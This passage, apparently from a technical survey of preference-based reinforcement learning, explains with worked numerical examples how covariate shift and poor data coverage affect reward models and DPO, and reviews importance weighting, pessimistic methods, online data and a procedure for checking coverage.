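Suppose a model writes summaries of one, two, three or four sentences, with true rewards of 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5 respectively. Annotators compare either a one-sentence summary with a two-sentence one, or a three-sentence summary with a four-sentence one. Under μ, 90 per cent of the pairs are the shorter kind. Training makes the summaries longer, so under π, 90 per cent are the longer kind.

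The reward model is linear, giving each summary a reward of b times its number of sentences. It therefore predicts the same probability, σ(b), that annotators will prefer the longer summary in every pair. Annotators actually choose the longer one 82 per cent of the time in short pairs and 38 per cent in long ones, so the best fit sets σ(b) to the average rate across all pairs.

| Data from | Average preference for the longer summary | Best slope b |
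|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.378 = 0.774 | 1.23 |
| π | 0.1 × 0.818 + 0.9 × 0.378 = 0.422 | −0.32 |

If π writes three-sentence and four-sentence summaries equally often, raising the log-odds of four sentences by a small amount changes the expected reward by −0.125 times that amount. The line fitted to μ's data gives +0.31 instead, so training makes the summaries even longer, and even unlimited labels from μ would not correct the sign.

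Importance weights of 1/9 for short pairs and 9 for long pairs restore π's proportions and the slope of −0.32. This corrects the gradient at the summary lengths π now produces, but the new line is wrong for short summaries. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size to 12 per cent of the number of comparisons.

A curve of the form bx + cx² would solve the problem without weights, because b = 3 and c = −0.5 fit both preferences exactly, whichever policy generated the pairs. But if μ had written only short summaries, the labels would determine only that b + 3c = 1.5. The difference in reward between three and four sentences, b + 7c, could then be anything, and weighting would not help because there would be no long pairs to weight.

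### Direct preference optimisation has the same problem

In DPO the policy supplies the score, so a policy class that is too limited has the same effect as a reward model that is too simple. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO with unlimited, correctly modelled labels minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(p(y, y′)‖q(y, y′)), summed over pairs of responses

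where n is the number of times annotators compared each pair. They give an example in which these counts alone make the policy worse. Three responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting policy chooses them equally often. The policy has a single parameter θ, which gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can't make A more likely without making B less likely.

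If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, fitting annotators' preference for A over C raises A's probability. With β = 1, it rises to 0.67 and B's falls to 0.09, although B is the best response. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. If the comparisons are between A and B instead, B's probability rises to 0.51 and the average reward to 2.20. The starting policy covers all three responses equally in both cases, so good coverage by that policy doesn't guarantee a higher reward. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can fit the labels without distorting the policy.

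### How large the error can become

The KL-penalised objective determines how far the policy moves from the data. According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), judging a reward model by the policy it produces means weighting its errors exponentially. The best policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Giving a response two more points of reward therefore multiplies its probability relative to another response by 7.4 when β = 1, and by 55 when β = 0.5. A weaker penalty makes the reward model's accuracy on rare, high-scoring responses much more important.

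Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error in J(π):

error in J(π) ≤ √E[w²] × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution)

The average of w² is taken under the generating policy, so the first factor is one over the square root of the effective sample size, expressed as a fraction of the total sample size. In the cup task this factor is about 2.35, so if a reward model has a typical error of 0.1 on μ's rollouts, the estimate of J(π) could be off by up to 0.235, two thirds of the real difference between μ and π. The bound covers any reward error, including error from too few labels. Comparisons alone are not enough to calculate the bound, because the second factor requires the true reward.

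Labels from behaviour closer to the current policy reduce the first factor, and a better fit reduces the second. Tang and colleagues don't derive how to divide a labelling budget between the two. Pessimistic methods instead lower the estimated reward where data are sparse.

### Putting the weights in the reward model's loss

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama treat overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. Overoptimisation is the common pattern in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the behaviour stagnates or falls. Their method keeps the old comparisons but weights each one in the reward model's loss:

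weighted loss = E[ −w log σ(margin) ], with pairs drawn from μ

w = π(y⁺|x) π(y⁻|x) / ( μ(y⁺|x) μ(y⁻|x) )

The ratios for both responses appear because both would have to come from π. The probability of the label cancels, since annotators judge the same pair in the same way whoever wrote it. With enough data, the weighted fit approaches the best reward model in the class for π's pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on those pairs exceeds the best possible by at most

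4W·R(N) + W·C·√(2 ln(2/δ)/N)

where N is the number of comparisons, W the largest weight and C the largest possible loss on one pair. R(N) measures how easily the reward models could fit random labels, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Both terms grow with W, so the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows with W². In the cup task, a pair's largest weight is 7.2 × 7.2, or about 52, so the same guarantee needs about 2,700 times as many comparisons as without a change of policy. This is a worst case, but whole responses can have far larger weights.

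Refitting after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train the policy on 100,000 generated samples, calculate the weights for the new policy, refit the reward model to the original labels, and repeat. They also set the KL penalty's reference policy to the policy from the end of the previous stage, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate for that policy. At the start of each new stage, they reset the value network, which estimates expected reward during training, and the information the optimiser has stored about earlier gradients.

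Shorter stages gave worse results, even though they should approximate the theory better. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the new value network is too inaccurate at the start of each stage. Practical training problems can therefore outweigh the benefit of a more current reward model.

### Results with a simulated annotator

The first demonstration of the method used a task with an action made up of two numbers and a bumpy reward. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it could fit the reward well in only one area at a time. Ordinary training improved the policy and then made it worse. With full importance weights, three stages brought the policy close to the optimum.

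The language-model experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot instructions. A larger reward model replaced the annotators. It labelled about 278,000 pairs and was later used to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the datasets' reference answers. The baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. The table gives win rates in per cent.

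| Task and model | Before RLHF | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

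(The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a value network.)

The method beats the baseline in every row, and on summaries the three-stage version generated no more samples than PPO. With the smallest model, it took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent. Only the first row is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia model.

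### Did the weights cause the improvement?

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the formula's weights to the power 0.001 to reduce their variance. If the current policy is e^100 times as likely as μ to produce a pair, the pair's weight becomes e^0.1, or about 1.1. In the summary example, weighting the long pairs by 1.1 would move the slope from 1.23 to 1.21, when it should be −0.32.

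The main experiments restricted the weights further by dividing π's probability by a mixture of 90 per cent μ and 10 per cent π, instead of by μ's probability alone. This ratio can't exceed 10, so the weight, which is the ratio raised to the power 0.001, can't exceed 1.002. A pair that π is very unlikely to produce can still lose some influence, but even a ratio of e^(−100) only lowers its weight to 0.90.

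A test of different exponents, with two stages and without the mixture, suggests that the size of the weights hardly matters:

| Exponent | Weight for a ratio of e^100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3 |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3 |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2 |

PPO scored 64.4 in the same test. If weighting produced the gain, most of the gain should have disappeared in the first row, where the weights are almost equal. The paper justifies the exponent 0.001 as giving roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios in a 106-token response, but the geometric mean requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. The closest value tested, 0.01, gave the same win rate as 0.001.

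Another experiment, with one run per version, separates the effects of some of the other changes. PPO scored 59.6 per cent, and resetting the value network and optimiser raised this only to 60.0. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model gave 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 after two stages and 71.7 after three. Moving the reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to interpret because results vary so much between runs.

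Moving the reference weakens the penalty. If each stage trains a flexible policy to convergence, the first stage multiplies μ's probabilities by exp(r₁/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r₂/β), and so on. After m stages the policy is proportional to

μ(y|x) · exp( r̄(x, y) / (β/m) )

where r̄ is the average of the m reward models. Three stages thus have the same optimum as one stage with a third of the penalty and an average of three reward models. Ackermann and colleagues tried weaker penalties in ordinary PPO, which helped but didn't match their method. That test didn't include the averaging. If the refitted models make somewhat different mistakes, their average will usually be more accurate than any one of them, even if every weight is 1.

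The experiments don't include a control that refits the reward model with all weights equal to 1. Running this control several times would show whether importance weighting contributes anything to the language-model results. The theory and the two-number task still support weighting when the reward model is too simple and the ratios are manageable.

Weights in the policy update correct a different error, which arises because the policy has changed since it generated the responses in a batch. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates this error on school-level maths problems by using each batch for 32 consecutive updates. Two methods with clipped ratios matched the on-policy accuracy of about 53 per cent. Ignoring the change of policy lowered accuracy by roughly four points. Unclipped ratios did no better, and in one of two runs they did clearly worse.

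### Weighting by the current policy alone

In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) weight the pairs in DPO's loss. They imagine drawing pairs of responses from the current policy and keeping those already labelled in the dataset. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to π(y⁺|x)π(y⁻|x), so weighted preference optimisation (WPO) multiplies the pair's loss by this product. Training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

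The formula does not divide by μ, so the method needs no policy labels. It would be exact if the dataset contained every possible pair once, but real datasets contain more of the responses that μ favours. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the weights are a correct importance correction only if μ is uniform. In the summary example, μ produced nine times as many short pairs as long ones, so weighting short pairs by 0.1 and long pairs by 0.9 gives both kinds the same total influence. The slope becomes 0.40, which still has the wrong sign.

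The practical version moves further from the derivation. The probability of a whole response is tiny, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. If the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this average is 0.38, and the second token counts as 0.79 instead of 0.3. Without this step, a response would get less weight merely because many continuations were plausible.

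WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6 to 24.4 per cent for a Mistral model and from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent for a Llama model, averaged over five runs. Without the adjustment for the policy's uncertainty, the Mistral model reached 22.0 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues used that simpler version and describe its improvement over DPO as consistent, but in their results it beats DPO in only three of the six combinations of task and model.

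Weighting each pair only by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the preferred response usually did worse than DPO. Correcting for covariate shift requires both factors, so that correction probably isn't the main reason for the gain. A more likely reason is that much of DPO's training goes into making unlikely responses even less likely, and the weights shift training toward mistakes the model still makes.

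### Fresh labels and outdated references

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses removes the need for importance weights, but the quality of the labels still depends on their source. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new pair. The guide lists the absence of distribution shift as an advantage. This holds for the responses, but the reward model may have been trained on an older policy's responses, in which case its errors pass into the new labels.

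*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) avoids repeated refitting by giving the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal values the network computes while processing text. These values can show how the policy has changed but contain no new information about what people prefer.

A model's own responses are not always better training data than responses from other models. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama learned better from its own responses, while Mistral, whose own answers were poorer, learned slightly better from other models' responses. Both did best with a mixture of their own responses and good ones from GPT-4 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting old data doesn't fully replace new data from the current policy.

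When developers must use another model's data, they can first fine-tune their own model to bring it closer to that data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests DPO on preference data collected for a different family of image-and-text models. Training was slow and its gradients were unstable. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, and using the result as the reference policy, made training more stable. Rafailov and colleagues proposed the same remedy for when the policy that generated the data is unknown.

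Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, found that even a reference policy already trained on preferences gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45 per cent of pairs. In their example, the reference's log-probability for the preferred response is 3 lower than for the rejected one, and training has reduced the gap to 1. With β = 1, DPO's margin is 2, so the gradient factor is only 0.12, although the trained model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Their method sets the reference's gap to zero in pairs where the reference assigns the rejected response the higher probability, which raises the factor in this example to 0.73.

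Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41 per cent over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. At a margin of 2, the predicted chance that annotators choose the preferred response is 88 per cent. If they choose it that often, DPO has fitted the pair correctly, and the model still gives the other response a higher probability because of the KL penalty. Ignoring the reference in these pairs therefore also changes the objective, since it removes the penalty's influence exactly where the labels and the reference disagree.

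## Checking coverage and working with unknown generating policies

Importance weights, reward models and direct preference optimisation all become unreliable when behaviour common under the target policy is rare in the data. A concentrability coefficient measures this mismatch, and the number of comparisons a method needs grows with it.

### Measuring coverage

The stricter of two common versions is the largest importance weight. The milder one is the average weight over actions drawn from π:

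C∞ = max π(a)/μ(a)

C = Σ π(a)²/μ(a), summed over all actions

Once the arm in the cup task holds the cup, μ lifts slowly 20 per cent of the time and π does so 90 per cent of the time. The largest weight is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the average weight under π is 0.9²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.8 = 4.06. If μ never lifted slowly, both would be infinite. For whole rollouts, the largest weight, C∞, is 7.2 and the average under π, C, is 5.5. The effective sample size is 1/5.5, or 18 per cent, of the number of rollouts.

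Single-policy coverage is the coefficient of one policy, usually the best one. All-policy coverage is the largest coefficient of any policy the learner could choose. Suppose μ lifted slowly 95 per cent of the time and fast otherwise. A policy that always lifts slowly would have a coefficient of 1.05, but the all-policy coefficient would be 20 because the learner could also choose a policy that always lifts fast.

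*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 result for data with observed rewards. If the best policy's coefficient is finite, a sample size proportional to it is enough to come close to that policy. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the generating policy.

### How a rare action comes to look best

Let Ĵ be the estimated value, π\* the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest estimate. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π\*),

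J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is small if the data cover the best policy. The second is the estimation error for the policy the learner picks, and the learner tends to pick policies whose value it overestimates. A method that uses its estimate without allowing for error therefore needs all-policy coverage.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions. Actions A and C have an average reward of 1, and B has 1.5. The generating policy chooses A 4 per cent of the time, B 93 per cent and C 3 per cent. The policy that always chooses B has a coefficient of 1.08, but the all-policy coefficient is 33.

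If the rewards are fixed at these averages, annotators prefer B to either alternative 62 per cent of the time. A hundred random pairs typically contain about seven comparisons of A with B and five or six of C with B. If there are seven and five, A has a 25 per cent chance of winning most of its comparisons with B, and C has a 28 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them looks better than B is 46 per cent. With ten times as many pairs, this chance falls to about 4 per cent.

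More alternatives make the problem worse. If B had twenty such alternatives, each compared with it five times, at least one would almost certainly look better than B. A language model has far more possible responses than that, and most appear in no comparison.

### Choosing a policy that does well under every plausible reward

Pessimistic methods judge each policy by the worst reward function still consistent with the labels. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) first keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the best fit. Across these reward functions, they then find each policy's smallest advantage over a reference distribution, usually the logged behaviour, and choose the policy for which this smallest advantage is largest. They have to subtract the reference's expected reward because comparisons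 determine only differences in reward.

Suppose C has won three of its five comparisons with B. The best estimate puts C ahead by 0.41, but if the set includes every gap whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the maximum, the true gap could be anywhere from −1.43 to 2.48. Leaving A aside, always choosing C could be 1.39 worse than the average logged action. The pessimistic choice is B, because nearly all logged actions are B and always choosing it could therefore be at most 0.08 worse than their average.

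Pessimism removes the need for all-policy coverage. Let G(π) be a policy's true advantage over the logged behaviour and L(π) its smallest advantage under any reward in the set. If the set contains the true reward, L(π̂) ≤ G(π̂). Since π̂ has the largest L, L(π̂) ≥ L(π\*). Therefore

G(π\*) − G(π̂) ≤ G(π\*) − L(π\*)

The right-hand side involves only the best policy. The same argument works for any other target policy, including the logged behaviour, so with high probability the resulting policy is no worse than the one that generated the data.

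The number of comparisons needed also depends on how large the reward differences can be, because labels carry little information about the size of a large gap. In the bound by Zhan and colleagues, the requirement grows with κ², where κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function. For the logistic function, κ is about 5 if returns differ by at most 1 and about 150 if they can differ by 5, so the wider range multiplies the requirement by nearly 900. If annotators compare single actions by their optimal advantage instead, κ depends on the largest advantage, which can be much smaller than the largest return.

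Their coverage coefficient also depends on the class of reward functions. In the earlier example of summaries, comparisons among summaries of one, two and three sentences determine both parameters of the curve bx + cx². The curve then gives the reward of a four-sentence summary, even if the data contain none and the importance weight is infinite. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the reward follows such a curve.

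Searching over all policies and all plausible rewards is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues suggest training the policy and the reward function against each other, with a penalty that keeps the reward function consistent with the labels. They did not test this version.

### Covering steps is easier than covering whole rollouts

Coverage is much easier to achieve for single steps than for whole rollouts. If μ picks between two actions at random and π always picks the first, the ratio at each step is 2, but over ten steps it is 1,024.

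Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is not always enough when labels apply to whole rollouts. In a simplified version of their example, a robot goes left or right at each of two steps, and its state stays the same. Half the rollouts come from a policy that always goes left and then right, and the other half come from a policy that always goes right and then left. Under one possible reward function, each left move earns 1 and each right move earns 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed.

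Every logged rollout has a return of 1 under both reward functions, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way. The data contain both moves equally often at both steps, but we can't learn from any number of preference labels whether the robot should go left twice or right twice. Any policy will fall at least 1 short of the optimum under one of the two functions. Policy labels wouldn't help, because the missing information concerns the reward.

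A single policy that goes left half the time at each step would produce the same step-by-step frequencies. A quarter of its rollouts would go left twice and another quarter right twice, and comparing the two groups would answer the question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step-by-step coverage is enough, up to factors polynomial in the length of the task, when all the data come from one policy that chooses actions based on the current state.

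Their proof rules out reward errors that stay hidden because they cancel within a rollout. For example, a wrong reward model might overrate the first half of every logged rollout and underrate the second half by the same amount, leaving the total correct. If μ often passes through a given state, its rollouts combine different routes to that state with different continuations. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if the error before the state is nearly the same for every route and the error after it is nearly the same for every continuation.

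Developers who pool data from several policies should calculate coverage separately for each one. One policy is enough if it covers the target policy well and the dataset has enough comparisons between that policy's own rollouts.

When a language model is described token by token, different beginnings can't lead to the same state, so step-by-step coverage is essentially the same as coverage of whole responses, as Jia and colleagues note. Pooling models does not create the left-right problem here, but the coverage coefficient can be very large because the token ratios multiply.

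### What the 2026 bounds guarantee

Ren and Xie combine step-by-step coverage with pessimism. Their algorithm looks for a reward and a value function that fit the data while making the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the logged actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions that this value function rates highly, and repeats. For n comparisons of rollouts with H steps, the final policy π̂ satisfies

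J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ a constant × H² √(C/n)

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here C is the best policy's largest step-by-step ratio, and the constant depends on the preference model. Quadrupling C doubles the possible loss, as does cutting the number of comparisons to a quarter.

The bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that the value functions are flexible enough. It also assumes that both rollouts in each pair are independent draws from the same μ. Pairs that developers select for disagreement violate this last condition, as do the pairs in PPL's online tests, which compared the newest policy with an earlier one.

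Ren and Xie's lower bound for data with one numerical label per rollout corresponds to a worst-case loss of at least a constant times H²/√n, even when C is at most 2. With a reward at every step, the known lower bound on the number of rollouts needed is smaller by a factor of H. For a 20-step task, replacing step rewards with one total could therefore require about 20 times as many rollouts. Ren and Xie do not prove a matching lower bound for comparisons.

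These results assume that the return is a sum of step rewards. If a rollout counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie show that the number of labelled rollouts can grow as 2ᴴ. Their bound implies that guaranteeing an expected loss below one eighth in a 20-step task takes at least 262,144 rollouts in the worst case. A multi-step proof in which one wrong step invalidates the result has this structure, so labels on intermediate steps can be much more valuable for such proofs.

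### Offline and online preference training

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs all-policy coverage even if it has learned the reward accurately on responses like those in the data. Suppose the data contain two responses to a prompt, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and annotators prefer one 80 per cent of the time. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the trained policy is four times as likely to produce the preferred response as the other. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 achieve this, but so do 0.08 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.9 on a response that nobody has judged.

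Online RLHF limits this drift because it applies the KL penalty to new responses that the policy generates during training. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that limit. This can still be difficult. With R = 5 and β = 0.5, the limit is 20, which would allow the policy to always give a response that the reference model produces about twice in a billion attempts.

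Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which trains on old comparisons with DPO's loss but applies a KL penalty to fresh responses. It needs no new labels or reward model. In summarising Reddit posts, it raised the win rate from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, averaged over three runs. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. PPO still had a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up.

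The theory behind HyPO assumes that the reference policy generated the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for all methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons. It also notes that if another language model wrote the responses, that model's coverage matters rather than the reference policy's. If the data are far from the target policy, a reference policy close to the target does not make up for it.

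### When the generating policy is unknown

UltraFeedback is a widely used preference dataset whose responses come from many language models. Each prompt has four responses, which GPT-4 scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Some of the models, including GPT-4, are proprietary, and the probabilities of their responses are unavailable. In the version that Barla and colleagues used, each pair consists of the highest-scoring response and one of the other three.

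This design breaks several assumptions behind the bounds. The two responses are not independent draws from one policy, because the scores help decide which responses form a pair. The higher-scored response also always wins, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the lower-scored one sometimes would. Developers also can't calculate importance weights, and a reference policy they trained themselves may behave quite differently from the models that wrote the responses.

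Some methods use the reference policy to estimate which responses the data cover. χ²PO adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, Σ π²/π_ref − 1. If the reference policy generated the data, this equals the coverage coefficient minus 1, so the penalty discourages poorly covered policies. If it didn't, the penalty can discourage the wrong policies. In a second test with the three actions, Barla and colleagues used a reference policy that chooses C 99.95 per cent of the time and B only 0.025 per cent. The coefficient for always choosing B then appears to be 4,000 instead of 1.08, and the penalty keeps χ²PO from choosing the best action.

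Another option is to estimate μ by training a model to imitate the logged responses, which must include the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. In the earlier two-response example, μ used A and B equally often, but A won 60 per cent of the comparisons. Imitating only the winners gives an estimated μ of 0.6 and 0.4, and the weighted win rate falls from the correct 0.58 to 0.50. This mistake gives 0.50 for every target policy, because the winners' frequencies in the data cancel the same frequencies in the weights.

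For the same reason, developers cannot use the substitute reference policy that Rafailov and colleagues train on preferred responses as an estimate of μ for weighting.

Training a model to imitate all responses can work when each response appears many times. With long responses, small errors in token probabilities multiply. The model also assigns some probability to responses that never appear in the data, so the calculated coefficient is finite even though there are no relevant labels. Deterministic pseudo-labels don't solve this, because they contain no information about what else μ might have done.

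SFT+DPO uses imitation in a third way, by adding a term to DPO's loss that rewards the policy for giving logged responses a high probability. Barla and colleagues used both preferred and rejected responses in this term to estimate the data distribution. SFT+DPO's guarantee requires a known policy that the data cover well.

### Pessimism from disagreement

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that doesn't estimate μ. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each with a modified DPO loss. It then puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

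Suppose three policies trained in this way already share a common scale:

| Action | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Policy 2 prefers C, perhaps because C won a few comparisons by chance in that policy's part of the data. The other two policies don't, so PEPO gives C a probability of 0.10, whereas averaging the three policies would give 0.23.

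The modified loss makes the estimates slightly more cautious. In the theoretical version, its effect is like adding two comparisons without a win to each action's record, so three wins in five become three in seven, or 43 per cent. The experiments use a constant adjustment instead, and changing its size made little difference.

PEPO's guarantee depends only on single-policy coverage. With N comparisons, the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective is at most of the order of

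√( C · e^R · X · A² / N )

where R is the largest possible reward, X the number of prompts and A the number of possible responses. The result is for the tabular setting, which treats every prompt and response separately and learns nothing about one from another. For a language model, A² is astronomically large, so the bound says nothing useful about a realistic dataset. It does show that a method can do without all-policy coverage and without knowing μ.

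The theory also requires more policies than the experiments used. For one prompt, three responses and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it requires 19, while the language-model experiments used two to four. Too many policies would leave each with too little data.

Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when L was large enough. The table gives win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for each method's best pass:

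| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO leads by about five points, but every result comes from one random seed, and the margins of error cover only variation between prompts. Barla and colleagues attribute the lead to the fact that PEPO does not need to know μ. They could test this directly by repeating the comparison with responses from the reference policy and checking whether the lead shrinks, but they did so only for the three-action problem.

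PEPO also combines several policies when generating text, while the other methods use one, so some of its advantage may come from combining models rather than from pessimism. One variant uses the average probability minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Barla and colleagues found that a multiple of 0.1 worked better than the theoretical value of 1.4 for three policies. A plain average of the same policies would be a useful control.

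Exact sampling from the combined policy is slow because it rejects most candidate responses. Generating and judging the benchmark answers took about 80 hours on one processor. Taking the lowest probability separately for each token reduced this to 1.25 hours, and the table's results use that shortcut. PEPO also does not produce a single network that developers could train further, so it fits best as the last stage of training.

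### A procedure for checking coverage

1. **Separate the sources.** Group the segments by generating policy as far as the records allow, and note how the developers formed the pairs. Calculate coverage within each group, because a pool can contain every step that π takes and still leave its reward undetermined.

2. **Test coverage on rollouts of π.** If μ's probabilities are available, generate a few hundred rollouts of π without labelling them and average π/μ over them. This average estimates C. Old rollouts can miss the problem entirely if μ never produces the behaviour that π prefers.

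3. **If μ is unknown, look for disagreement.** Train several reward models on separate parts of the comparisons. If they disagree much more about π's segments than about logged segments that they have not seen, coverage is probably poor. Agreement is weaker evidence, because similar models can make the same mistake.

4. **Label a small random sample from π.** With 200 new comparisons between its rollouts, the reward model's measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. This also tests for misspecification, which coverage alone can't reveal. DPO's validation loss is a poor substitute. In Barla and colleagues' runs, stopping where it was lowest selected worse models than continuing.

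5. **If coverage is poor, stay closer to the data.** Developers can strengthen the KL penalty, use a pessimistic method or deploy a mixture. Running μ for half of the cup rollouts and π for the other half lowers C from 5.5 to 2.1, but it also gives up half the improvement, with a success rate of 0.606 instead of 0.782.

6. **Collect new rollouts when the old ones lack the relevant behaviour.** More labels on old segments reduce noise but can't fill this gap. In a bound by Yang and colleagues for choosing comparisons from an existing dataset, one error term depends on coverage and the number of stored rollouts, and extra labels don't reduce it.

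Adding a modest share of new rollouts from π can greatly improve coverage. If one rollout in ten comes from π, no rollout of π can have a weight above 10 relative to the pool, however poor the original coverage was. In the cup task, C falls from 5.5 to 3.5. The new rollouts also need labels, and the reward model has to be refitted with them. Old data remain useful where they cover the task well. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that first imitate stored rollouts and then ask for preferences online, and proves that part of the regret from the online phase shrinks towards zero as the number of stored rollouts grows.
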